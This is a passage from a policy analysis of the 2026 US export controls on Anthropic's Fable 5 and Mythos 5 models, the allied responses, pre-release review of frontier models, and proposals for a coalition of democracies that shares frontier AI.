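Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. An administration official gave a more immediate reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and had failed to persuade it. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser,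 described the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product before safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's.

These are serious reasons. If a model finds flaws faster than defenders can repair them, even a few weeks' delay is useful, and the department can send a letter much faster than it can write a regulation. Waiting for proof of harm would not have been sensible, because withdrawing the model would not undo an attack that had already happened. The government also had few milder measures available. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies.

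Anthropic answered that other public models had the same capability, and that applying the government's standard to every developer would halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government did not publish the evaluation behind the order, so outsiders could not check which side was right. Anthropic later reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, before and after Anthropic improved them. That counts against the order, though the account is Anthropic's.

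Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on the government's own risk assessment and that a letter of this kind did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments normally review export licence applications, so an order affecting users in every country went through less review inside the government than a single shipment might.

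The lack of a published standard also made it hard for the government to answer questions about its motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic for this reason, though no public evidence proves it. With written criteria, the department could have shown that it would treat any developer the same way.

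Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted Congress to establish a process for doing so that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### How using a hosted model became an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government doesn't publish the letter. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one against all foreigners.

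Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, which the department had not used before, is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Some of the people affected were in the United States, and their use of the models counted as an export under the *deemed export* rule. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because people can carry knowledge across borders, as an Indian engineer could if she studied a controlled design in Boston and then returned to India. Lawful permanent residents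 of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but most people on work visas do.

The rule clearly applies to an employee who handles a model's weights, but it is much less clear that it applies to someone who types a question into a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user receives an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

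The government could have argued that a model's answers can be used to copy some of its abilities. In *distillation*, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying is not enough to bring software under the rule, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a model.

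Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument, that particular answers from the models might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the models from giving such answers, which was the point in dispute.

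Hosted access also differs from chips and weights in what a government has to check and how quickly a control takes effect.

| | Chips | Closed weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Hardware | A file | Questions and answers |
| What the seller must check | The buyer's headquarters and the destination | Who receives a copy | Who is using each account |
| What happens to existing users | Their chips keep working | Their copies keep working | They can lose the service within hours |

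On the evening of 12 June, a Brazilian company that used Fable 5 lost access to the model and kept only the answers it had saved, whereas a company refused a licence for new chips can keep using the ones it already has. Access to a model can be restored just as quickly, so a mistaken order does less lasting damage than a mistaken release of weights. But being able to cut off and restore access so easily also makes it tempting to act first and examine the evidence afterwards.

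### The allies ask for an exemption

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), which comprises the United States and six of its closest allies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official told the *New York Post* that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). A source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption.

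The official was right that if a hostile intelligence service could get round the safeguards, it could do so through an account in London as well as one in Dubai. But it could also use an account in Ohio, which the order would have left open if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. The argument therefore supports withdrawing the models from everyone or checking users more carefully, but not separating people by nationality.

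City AM reported that the government had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. This would explain why the order fit the reason given for it so poorly. Export law gave the department power over foreigners, and barring all of them at short notice was enough to shut down the whole service. If the report is right, the order is weak evidence that Washington distrusted its allies and stronger evidence that an alliance offers little protection, since the allies lost access through a dispute between an American company and the American government.

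Britain could also claim to have contributed, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. That work gave British users no right to the model and the British government no say in whether to withdraw it.

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News (2026). Brookings argued that the order labelled allies as adversaries and undermined the administration's own plan to build a global alliance on American AI.

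French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on gaining access to the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, its government might decide which French hospitals and banks could use a model, but if the partners were individual companies, someone in Washington or San Francisco would decide and France would have no formal role.

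The excluded foreign users had no hearing before the order and no appeal to a neutral body afterwards. The letter allowed for licence applications, but Anthropic had to make them, and Lutnick had published no standard for granting one. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether other public models had the same capability.

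At least one customer was able to challenge the order in an American court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

The two principles for giving outsiders a say lead to different results here. Lutnick's order bound Anthropic and required nothing of a bank in Toronto. On the narrow reading of the all-subjected principle, the bank was merely refused a service and had no claim to be consulted. The all-affected principle gives it a strong claim, particularly if it had been using Mythos to repair its own systems.

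### Release in two steps

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

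The employer now mattered more than the user's nationality. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American electricity company but not at a French one, even if the French company had joined Glasswing earlier that month. This makes some sense if the government wanted a reliable organisation to supervise users, but some foreign organisations could have met that standard too, since Anthropic had already required Glasswing partners to meet its security conditions. The annex gave priority to American infrastructure. A government can reasonably protect its own hospitals and power stations first, but that is a different reason from the risk of diversion.

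The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments from Anthropic that Lutnick cited. The company would look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The department could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

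Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Users in allied countries got it back at the same time as everyone else, as officials quoted by City AM had predicted. No ally had obtained a separate right to use the model that it could rely on in any future ban.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to offer it abroad, but said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to more American and foreign partners. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on the United States, since OpenAI is also American. Europeans could also look to open models or to plans for their own, but neither option gave them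 access to Mythos that summer.

Most allied governments had asked for access, but Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be included in making the rules, so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI released the model generally after the administration gave its approval in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government's request to OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic alone explains the June order.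 It also shows that the government could restrict a model without using export law.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the government was making this kind of approval routine through a programme called Gold Eagle, in which a central body would decide which organisations received early access to new models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the body's approval before adding partners to a launch, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House replied that participation was voluntary, while CNBC's sources described something closer to a requirement.

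The programme could be voluntary in law and still hard to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. After what had happened to Anthropic, most developers would take this warning seriously. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a licensing system that Congress has not authorised. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials could use secret lists to reward friends and punish opponents.

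Central review has some merit. Regular checks before release would be less disruptive than an emergency letter three days after it, and Anthropic had called for a lasting process. Access wasn't democratic when Anthropic alone controlled Glasswing either, and a bank in Madrid had no more right to a place then. But Anthropic had openly planned to admit more foreign organisations, and selling to them is part of its business. The government has security reasons to admit few of them, and they have no vote in American elections.

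The administration presented a finished framework to leading developers on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, and that the government did not plan to publish the framework, its thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The government has up to 30 days to review a model before release. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

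Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing detailed tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems could help an attacker. There is much less reason to keep secret the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. A government could publish the security measures it expects of a hospital or a foreign ministry without revealing how it tests models.

Since the November repeal of the control on closed weights, developers and foreign governments can no longer use its published threshold to judge which models might face restrictions. The Commerce Department had reserved the power to reimpose the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending another letter.

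## Proposals to keep frontier AI within a coalition of democracies

American allies had no right to use the two Anthropic models in June 2026, so they could only ask for an exemption. Three proposals would give allied democracies a lasting place in a group that shares frontier AI and withholds it from others. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *The Compute Coalition* four days before the order. In 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, outlined a joint allied project and a treaty on chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies the same year and has since revised the idea. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, these proposals start from democracy, though none applies it consistently.

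### Carnegie's compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy begin with the question of where companies choose to build. Their financial model estimates what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in ten countries, of which only the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an avowed autocracy. The model discounts future income by about 6% a year and values an American site at roughly $10 billion. Several changes would reduce that value:

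- a one-year delay: $543 million
- a doubling of electricity prices: $441 million
- the loss of typical state tax incentives: $338 million
- a moderate tariff on servers: $172 million

Delay is expensive because money received later is worth less. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion received a year late is worth 10 ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference, because about 80% of the upfront cost is computing equipment, and its price is much the same everywhere.

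The UAE ranks first in the model, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because its projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates are uncertain, especially outside the United States, and the ranking leaves out the war with Iran. A long war would drop the UAE to sixth place. The exact order is therefore unreliable, but the results suggest that companies left to themselves would not choose sites by regime type.

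Most of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's recommendations exclude nobody. They want democracies to approve data centres faster, manage their grids more flexibly and avoid subsidising a profitable industry. They also want democracies to work together to screen each other's investments faster, secure critical minerals and share safety research. Only one recommendation, an export system that favours members, resembles the Diffusion Rule, and they would prefer to negotiate that system with allies rather than impose it.

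The coalition would be a loose network without a treaty or votes. The United States would lead it, and other members would have influence in proportion to what they contributed, such as electricity, capital or quick permits. Likely members include Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India matters because its electricity would bring the coalition's total generation well above China's. In 2023, China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours and the United States about 4,300.

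The Gulf states would be business partners, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn against relying on them because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and their exposure to attack. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. The plan has no procedure for admitting other outsiders and promises them no benefits.

### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He therefore proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies share the cost of the necessary clusters. His closest model is the US-led F-35 fighter programme. Allies bought into different tiers, which determined how much technology they received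 and how early.

The allies would be liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield considers deciding by unanimity, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three because it could be blocked or outvoted. It would most likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult the other members, who could object or leave.

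The allies' threat to leave gives them some leverage, because the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield doubts that they could use this leverage fully, since the East Asian members rely on American military protection.

Either members would use the finished model through accounts, or licensed organisations in each member country would receive the weights. With accounts alone, an ally would help pay for the cluster but get only the rights of an authorised user.

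Belfield ranks this partnership above both a corporate and a purely American project on five of seven criteria. One is legitimacy, because several elected governments would back the partnership, though that advantage is small if only one of them makes the decisions. He also thinks chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would reduce frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

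Belfield discusses countries outside the partnership in a footnote. He accepts the argument that people who share the risks of AI should share its benefits, but observes that many international agreements are closer to deals. For example, poorer countries have traded access to their genetic resources for a share of the gains. He leaves open what they could offer in exchange for AI.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

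The other institution Belfield proposes, the Secure Chips Agreement, would determine which countries could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. He models it on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

The NPT is a bargain between the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and the treaty's other parties. The others give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III, the part that Belfield borrows, forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the agency's safeguards apply.

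In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would set safety and security rules for frontier AI and check whether countries followed them. Parties to the agreement would export advanced chips in bulk only to countries that passed. A country that failed could apply again after improving its rules. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

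| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What importing states promise | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | Regulation of frontier AI, and monitoring |
| What they receive | Peaceful nuclear technology | Advanced chips, and help from the agency in using AI |
| What the privileged states promise | To negotiate towards disarmament | To follow the agency's rules themselves |

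The agreement is fairer than the NPT in that Belfield's chip exporters would follow the same rules as their customers, whereas the treaty doesn't oblige the five nuclear powers to accept inspections. But the exporters would not promise to give up their advantage, even eventually. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not disarmed, and Belfield expects critics to say his agreement creates a similar divide.

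The NPT also sets no conditions on a country's form of government. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together, and dictatorships joined on the same terms as democracies. Belfield's test for importing chips likewise concerns regulation rather than form of government, so Saudi Arabia could pass it. However, he thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave out China. He defends the agreement as milder than the existing export controls because it gives China a way to regain access. But China could regain access only if an agency that excluded it were willing to inspect and certify it.

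### Amodei's entente

Amodei described the entente in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer its benefits to a growing group of countries that supported their strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even the adversaries would be better off if they accepted the offer and stopped competing.

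Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses the risks of AI, including its misuse by democracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His concerns included mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous weapons. He still opposed selling advanced AI chips to China. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), he compared selling Nvidia's H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

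Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, gives the fullest version of this proposal. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no common decision-making body. Democracies would join first, followed by less closely aligned countries willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally every country would join in the end.

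In 2024 Amodei asked new coalition members to support a political strategy. By 2026 he was asking them to meet standards of conduct, which a government can do without taking sides. The founders would have to meet those standards too. The standards include safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to the government's purchase of bulk personal data. He describes such purchases as legal under current American law, so on a strict reading the United States would not yet qualify.

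Amodei suggests that members could help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, but doesn't require it. Under Chips for Peace, a similar framework published by the research institute LawAI, members would commit to sharing the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from controls that slow them down. That is a reason to check his premises, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

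### Preventing misuse

Some governments would use frontier AI to spy on their citizens, crush opposition or attack their neighbours. This risk justifies excluding autocracies only if they are much more likely to do these things, withholding chips and weights would hinder them, and no milder safeguard would work as well.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy defend the first of these premises by arguing that AI could weaken restraints that autocrats have faced in the past. Autocrats needed skilled workers, who might demand rights, and effective armies, which might turn against them. AI could reduce their dependence on both. Autocracies may also be more prone to serious AI accidents because they tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before and after the Chernobyl disaster.

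But regime type predicts conduct poorly in individual cases. The philosopher John Rawls thought that liberal democracies seldom fight one another, but he noted in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that the United States had helped to overturn elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Regimes also change. South Korea appears on every list of likely members, yet its president declared martial law in December 2024. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, so a coalition that relied on its ratings would have had to exclude India and forgo its electricity.

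In an endnote, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reply that democracies fail too, but are better on average at airing dissent and correcting their mistakes. In South Korea, for example, parliament voted down martial law within hours and the constitutional court later removed the president. The average difference also matters to a supplier that cannot recall weights after handing them over. But a supplier can usually also check whether a particular government has spied on dissidents, attacked its neighbours or passed restricted goods to others. Regime type is therefore a good reason to examine an application closely, but not to reject it without review.

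### Accountability to citizens

A second argument is that democracies should control frontier AI because people should be able to remove whoever controls such a powerful technology, and voters in a democracy can do this, unlike the subjects of an autocracy.

Democratic governments answer to their own voters, not to foreigners. A Canadian who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could vote against the Canadian prime minister, who had no part in the order, but not against the American president. Belfield's partnership would have the same problem. If the American government merely consulted the British government before making a decision, British voters could still punish only the British government.

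Defenders can answer that an autocrat is accountable neither to foreigners nor to his own people, and that some accountability is better than none. Foreigners also benefit indirectly from a democracy's free press and independent courts. These are good reasons to prefer democratic control to autocratic control if those are the only choices, but they aren't reasons to deny the people affected by the rules a say in them.

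Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), offer a standard between these positions. They think it unrealistic to require full democracy at the global level. They also reject the view that the consent of states is sufficient, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice. Instead, they ask whether democratic states continue to consent to an institution, and whether it:

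- avoids serious injustice
- provides benefits that people could not get without it
- lives up to its own rules and aims
- gives outsiders enough information to criticise it and press for changes

A coalition of democracies would do well on consent, as long as its smaller members could really refuse. It would do worse on openness if it resembled the unpublished framework that American developers accepted in August 2026.

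Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that discussions of AI governance focus too much on good outcomes and neglect how decisions are made. They hold that global governance must meet at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate. Under this stricter standard, a coalition could produce safe and useful AI and still lack the right to make rules for everyone else.

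Democracies have a strong claim to govern their own laboratories because their governments are accountable, but that claim is weaker when they use their control of the supply chain to govern laboratories elsewhere.

### Agreement among a few

Small groups with similar interests usually reach agreement faster than large ones, and AI is developing too quickly for a long negotiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, took well over a decade to settle its model agreement on inspections. Belfield points out that the key companies in the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so his agreement needs only a few governments to participate actively.

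This argument supports a small group but gives no reason to limit it to democracies. The five chip producers happen to be democracies. The NPT depended on early agreement between two rivals, one of them a dictatorship, because a treaty between allies would have left the other side unconstrained. A coalition without China can write safety rules quickly, but the rules will not bind China, the country its members worry about most.

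Defenders of the coalition can reply that it would start small and expand. Existing rules would make later negotiations easier, and the prospect of getting chips would give outsiders a reason to take part. This incentive is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. However, countries that joined later would have to accept rules they had not helped to write. The founders could reduce this unfairness by setting a date to renegotiate the rules with the new members.

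### Contribution

Democracies can also claim control because they have contributed most of the chip designs, factories and capital behind frontier AI. They could contribute more capital, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main fund.

But a country's ability to contribute is not closely tied to whether it is a democracy. The UAE can offer money, electricity and fast construction, while many poor democracies can offer none of these. If membership depends on contribution, the UAE has a better claim than Malawi. The coalition may still refuse money from a dangerous partner, but then it is excluding that partner because of the danger, not because of a lack of contribution.

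Contribution is a more useful argument for allies already inside the coalition. If Japan pays for part of a cluster and supplies indispensable equipment for it, it can reasonably ask for a vote. The argument therefore counts against Belfield's expectation that the United States would decide alone.

### A lead that buys time for safety

Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* summarises Amodei's view that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A large lead is supposed to make both possible, because a developer far ahead of its rivals has time to stop and test a model. For this to work, excluding rivals must lengthen the lead, the leaders must use it for safety, and the rivals must not respond in a way that makes everyone less safe.

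The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that in a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), "the only winners will be machines". He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so winning the race would not help the winner. Excluding a rival could also provoke it. Belfield writes that a state which expects to lose can give in, negotiate or threaten to escalate, for instance with cyberattacks, a blockade or military strikes.

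Supporters of exclusion can argue that China was already competing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put its spending on the AI supply chain at more than $150 billion since 2014, eight years before the American chip controls of 2022, and cite a further package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024. These figures suggest that exclusion didn't start the race, but they don't show whether it made the race faster.

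Belfield replies that a joint project would alarm rivals less than a purely American one. A president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to take part. The project could also show its risk assessments to China. Allied participation would reassure rivals only if the allies had enough influence to object, which is another reason to give them a vote.

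The weakest premise is that the leaders would use the time for safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with one another, and a lead over China does not reduce that competition. Belfield would merge the frontier projects into one, although this would concentrate power in it. Amodei relies on mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Without a measure of this kind, a coalition could stay years ahead of China and still release models too early.

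### People who did not choose their rulers

Excluding countries by regime type affects their people as well as their governments. A doctor in Hanoi might lose a diagnostic tool because of Vietnam's government, though she has no more say over it than a doctor in Lisbon does. This seems backwards if the case for democracy is that governments should answer to the people they rule. The online essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes the related complaint that Amodei treats China as a threat and loses sight of its people, who want and fear much the same things as anyone else.

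Rawls is often the first philosopher that defenders of a liberal alliance turn to, but he gives them only limited support. He distinguished liberal peoples from *decent* peoples, who are not democratic but respect basic human rights, do not attack others and consult their members. He thought liberal peoples should treat decent peoples as equals, and that refusing them respect would cause needless resentment. He also opposed government subsidies meant to make decent peoples more liberal. This objection counts against Amodei's 2024 offer, which tied AI's benefits to support for promoting democracy.

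Rawls was much harsher towards *outlaw states*, which threaten others or violate human rights. He accepted that liberal peoples might keep nuclear weapons to deter them. But he insisted on distinguishing an outlaw state's leaders from its civilians, who do not control what their leaders do. He also recognised a duty to help *burdened societies*, which are too poor or disorganised to sustain decent institutions. A Rawlsian coalition could therefore refuse chips to an aggressor, but it would have to admit some non-democracies and help many countries that could offer it nothing. Rawls's main example of a decent society was imaginary, and people disagree about which real countries qualify.

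A practical reply is that suppliers cannot always help a country's people without strengthening its state. A government can seize a data centre or order a local company to hand over model weights. This risk is serious for chips and weights but smaller for hosted access, which the owner can withdraw. A hospital could use a hosted medical model without its government gaining a computing cluster. In 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and a coalition could make a similar exception for medicine, education and basic research.

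### Conditions for justified exclusion

The misuse and safety-lead arguments can justify keeping some resources from some governments. The other three arguments mostly support particular ways of governing a coalition. An exclusion based on misuse or safety would still have to meet five conditions.

Refusing a whole country must be necessary, so the coalition should name the harm it fears and explain why a milder measure would not prevent it. Belfield describes several such measures that engineers could build into chips. A chip could answer a timed signal to confirm its location, or stop working unless its supplier kept renewing a digital permit. If these features prove reliable, the case for refusing whole countries weakens, and the coalition should reconsider doing so.

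A restriction must also be proportionate, covering no more people and resources than the danger requires. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates are less than 1% of high-end chips. He also suggests limiting how fast exported chips can communicate with one another, so that a buyer could use them for ordinary work but not combine them into a cluster for frontier training. A coalition might refuse to give a government the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks but still sell these limited chips to that country's universities.

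The criteria should be public and apply to members as well as applicants. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for protecting model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third. A coalition could require everyone to meet a certain level, but it could not fairly reject an applicant for missing a level that its own laboratories had also missed. Exceptions for friends are also damaging. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India, which had never signed the NPT, and this weakened the reward for states that had signed.

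Someone other than the excluding government should review the decision. In a 2004 article on preventive war, Buchanan and Keohane proposed that states wanting to use force agree beforehand to let an impartial body examine their reasons afterwards, and face penalties if those reasons proved false. A similar rule for AI would let a government block access quickly in an emergency, as the United States did in June 2026, but require it to show its evidence to independent reviewers within weeks. Longer exclusions should expire unless the coalition renews them. The NPT's parties hold a review conference every five years, which would be far too long an interval for AI.

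Excluded countries also need a realistic route to membership. If the criterion is democracy, an autocratic government can qualify only by giving up power, so the offer of membership will not influence it. It could more easily agree to inspections, limits on surveillance and controls on re-export. Even clear criteria are not enough if existing members can block an applicant for other reasons. The European Union published its membership criteria in 1993 and accepted Türkiye as a candidate in 1999, but every member has a veto, and Türkiye is still not a member. An AI coalition could avoid this by letting an independent assessor decide when an applicant has met the standard, and by giving each new member the same vote as the founders.

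## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

When Carnegie published its plan for a compute coalition in June 2026, the United States was already leading Pax Silica, a group of states formed in December 2025. The group focuses on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. In July 2026, China founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Both groups admit autocracies as well as democracies, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

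### Pax Silica's first six months

*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. Signatories agree to cooperate on every layer of the supply chain, including energy, minerals, chips, data centres and frontier models. They also want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to act together against dumping and overcapacity. China is the obvious target, although the text doesn't name it. The declaration creates no council, secretariat or vote, and sets no conditions for joining. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but the text doesn't define a trusted partner.

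Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but was only a "guest contributor" at the launch, alongside Canada, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. When a reporter asked Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, why Taiwan was not a full member, he said new members could join within months (Chen, Wu and Gorin, *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*). Taiwan is still an observer, most likely because almost no member recognises it as a state.

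Pax Silica grew quickly after that. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* describes an alliance of 15 countries, including India, Qatar, the UAE, the Philippines and four Nordic and southern European states. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced nine new signatories, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026.

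The European Commission signed for the European Union on the same day. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the reasons as better coordination among trusted allies and new opportunities for European business. Only seven of the EU's 27 members have also signed in their own names. The others, including France, Spain and Poland, take part only through the EU.

At the summit, the United States launched a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity, which commits signatories to pro-growth AI policies. By August, 35 countries had signed it. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," Helberg said, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). When he spoke, the Commerce Department had been barring foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models for 13 days.

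### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second, more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would probably sign within the week.

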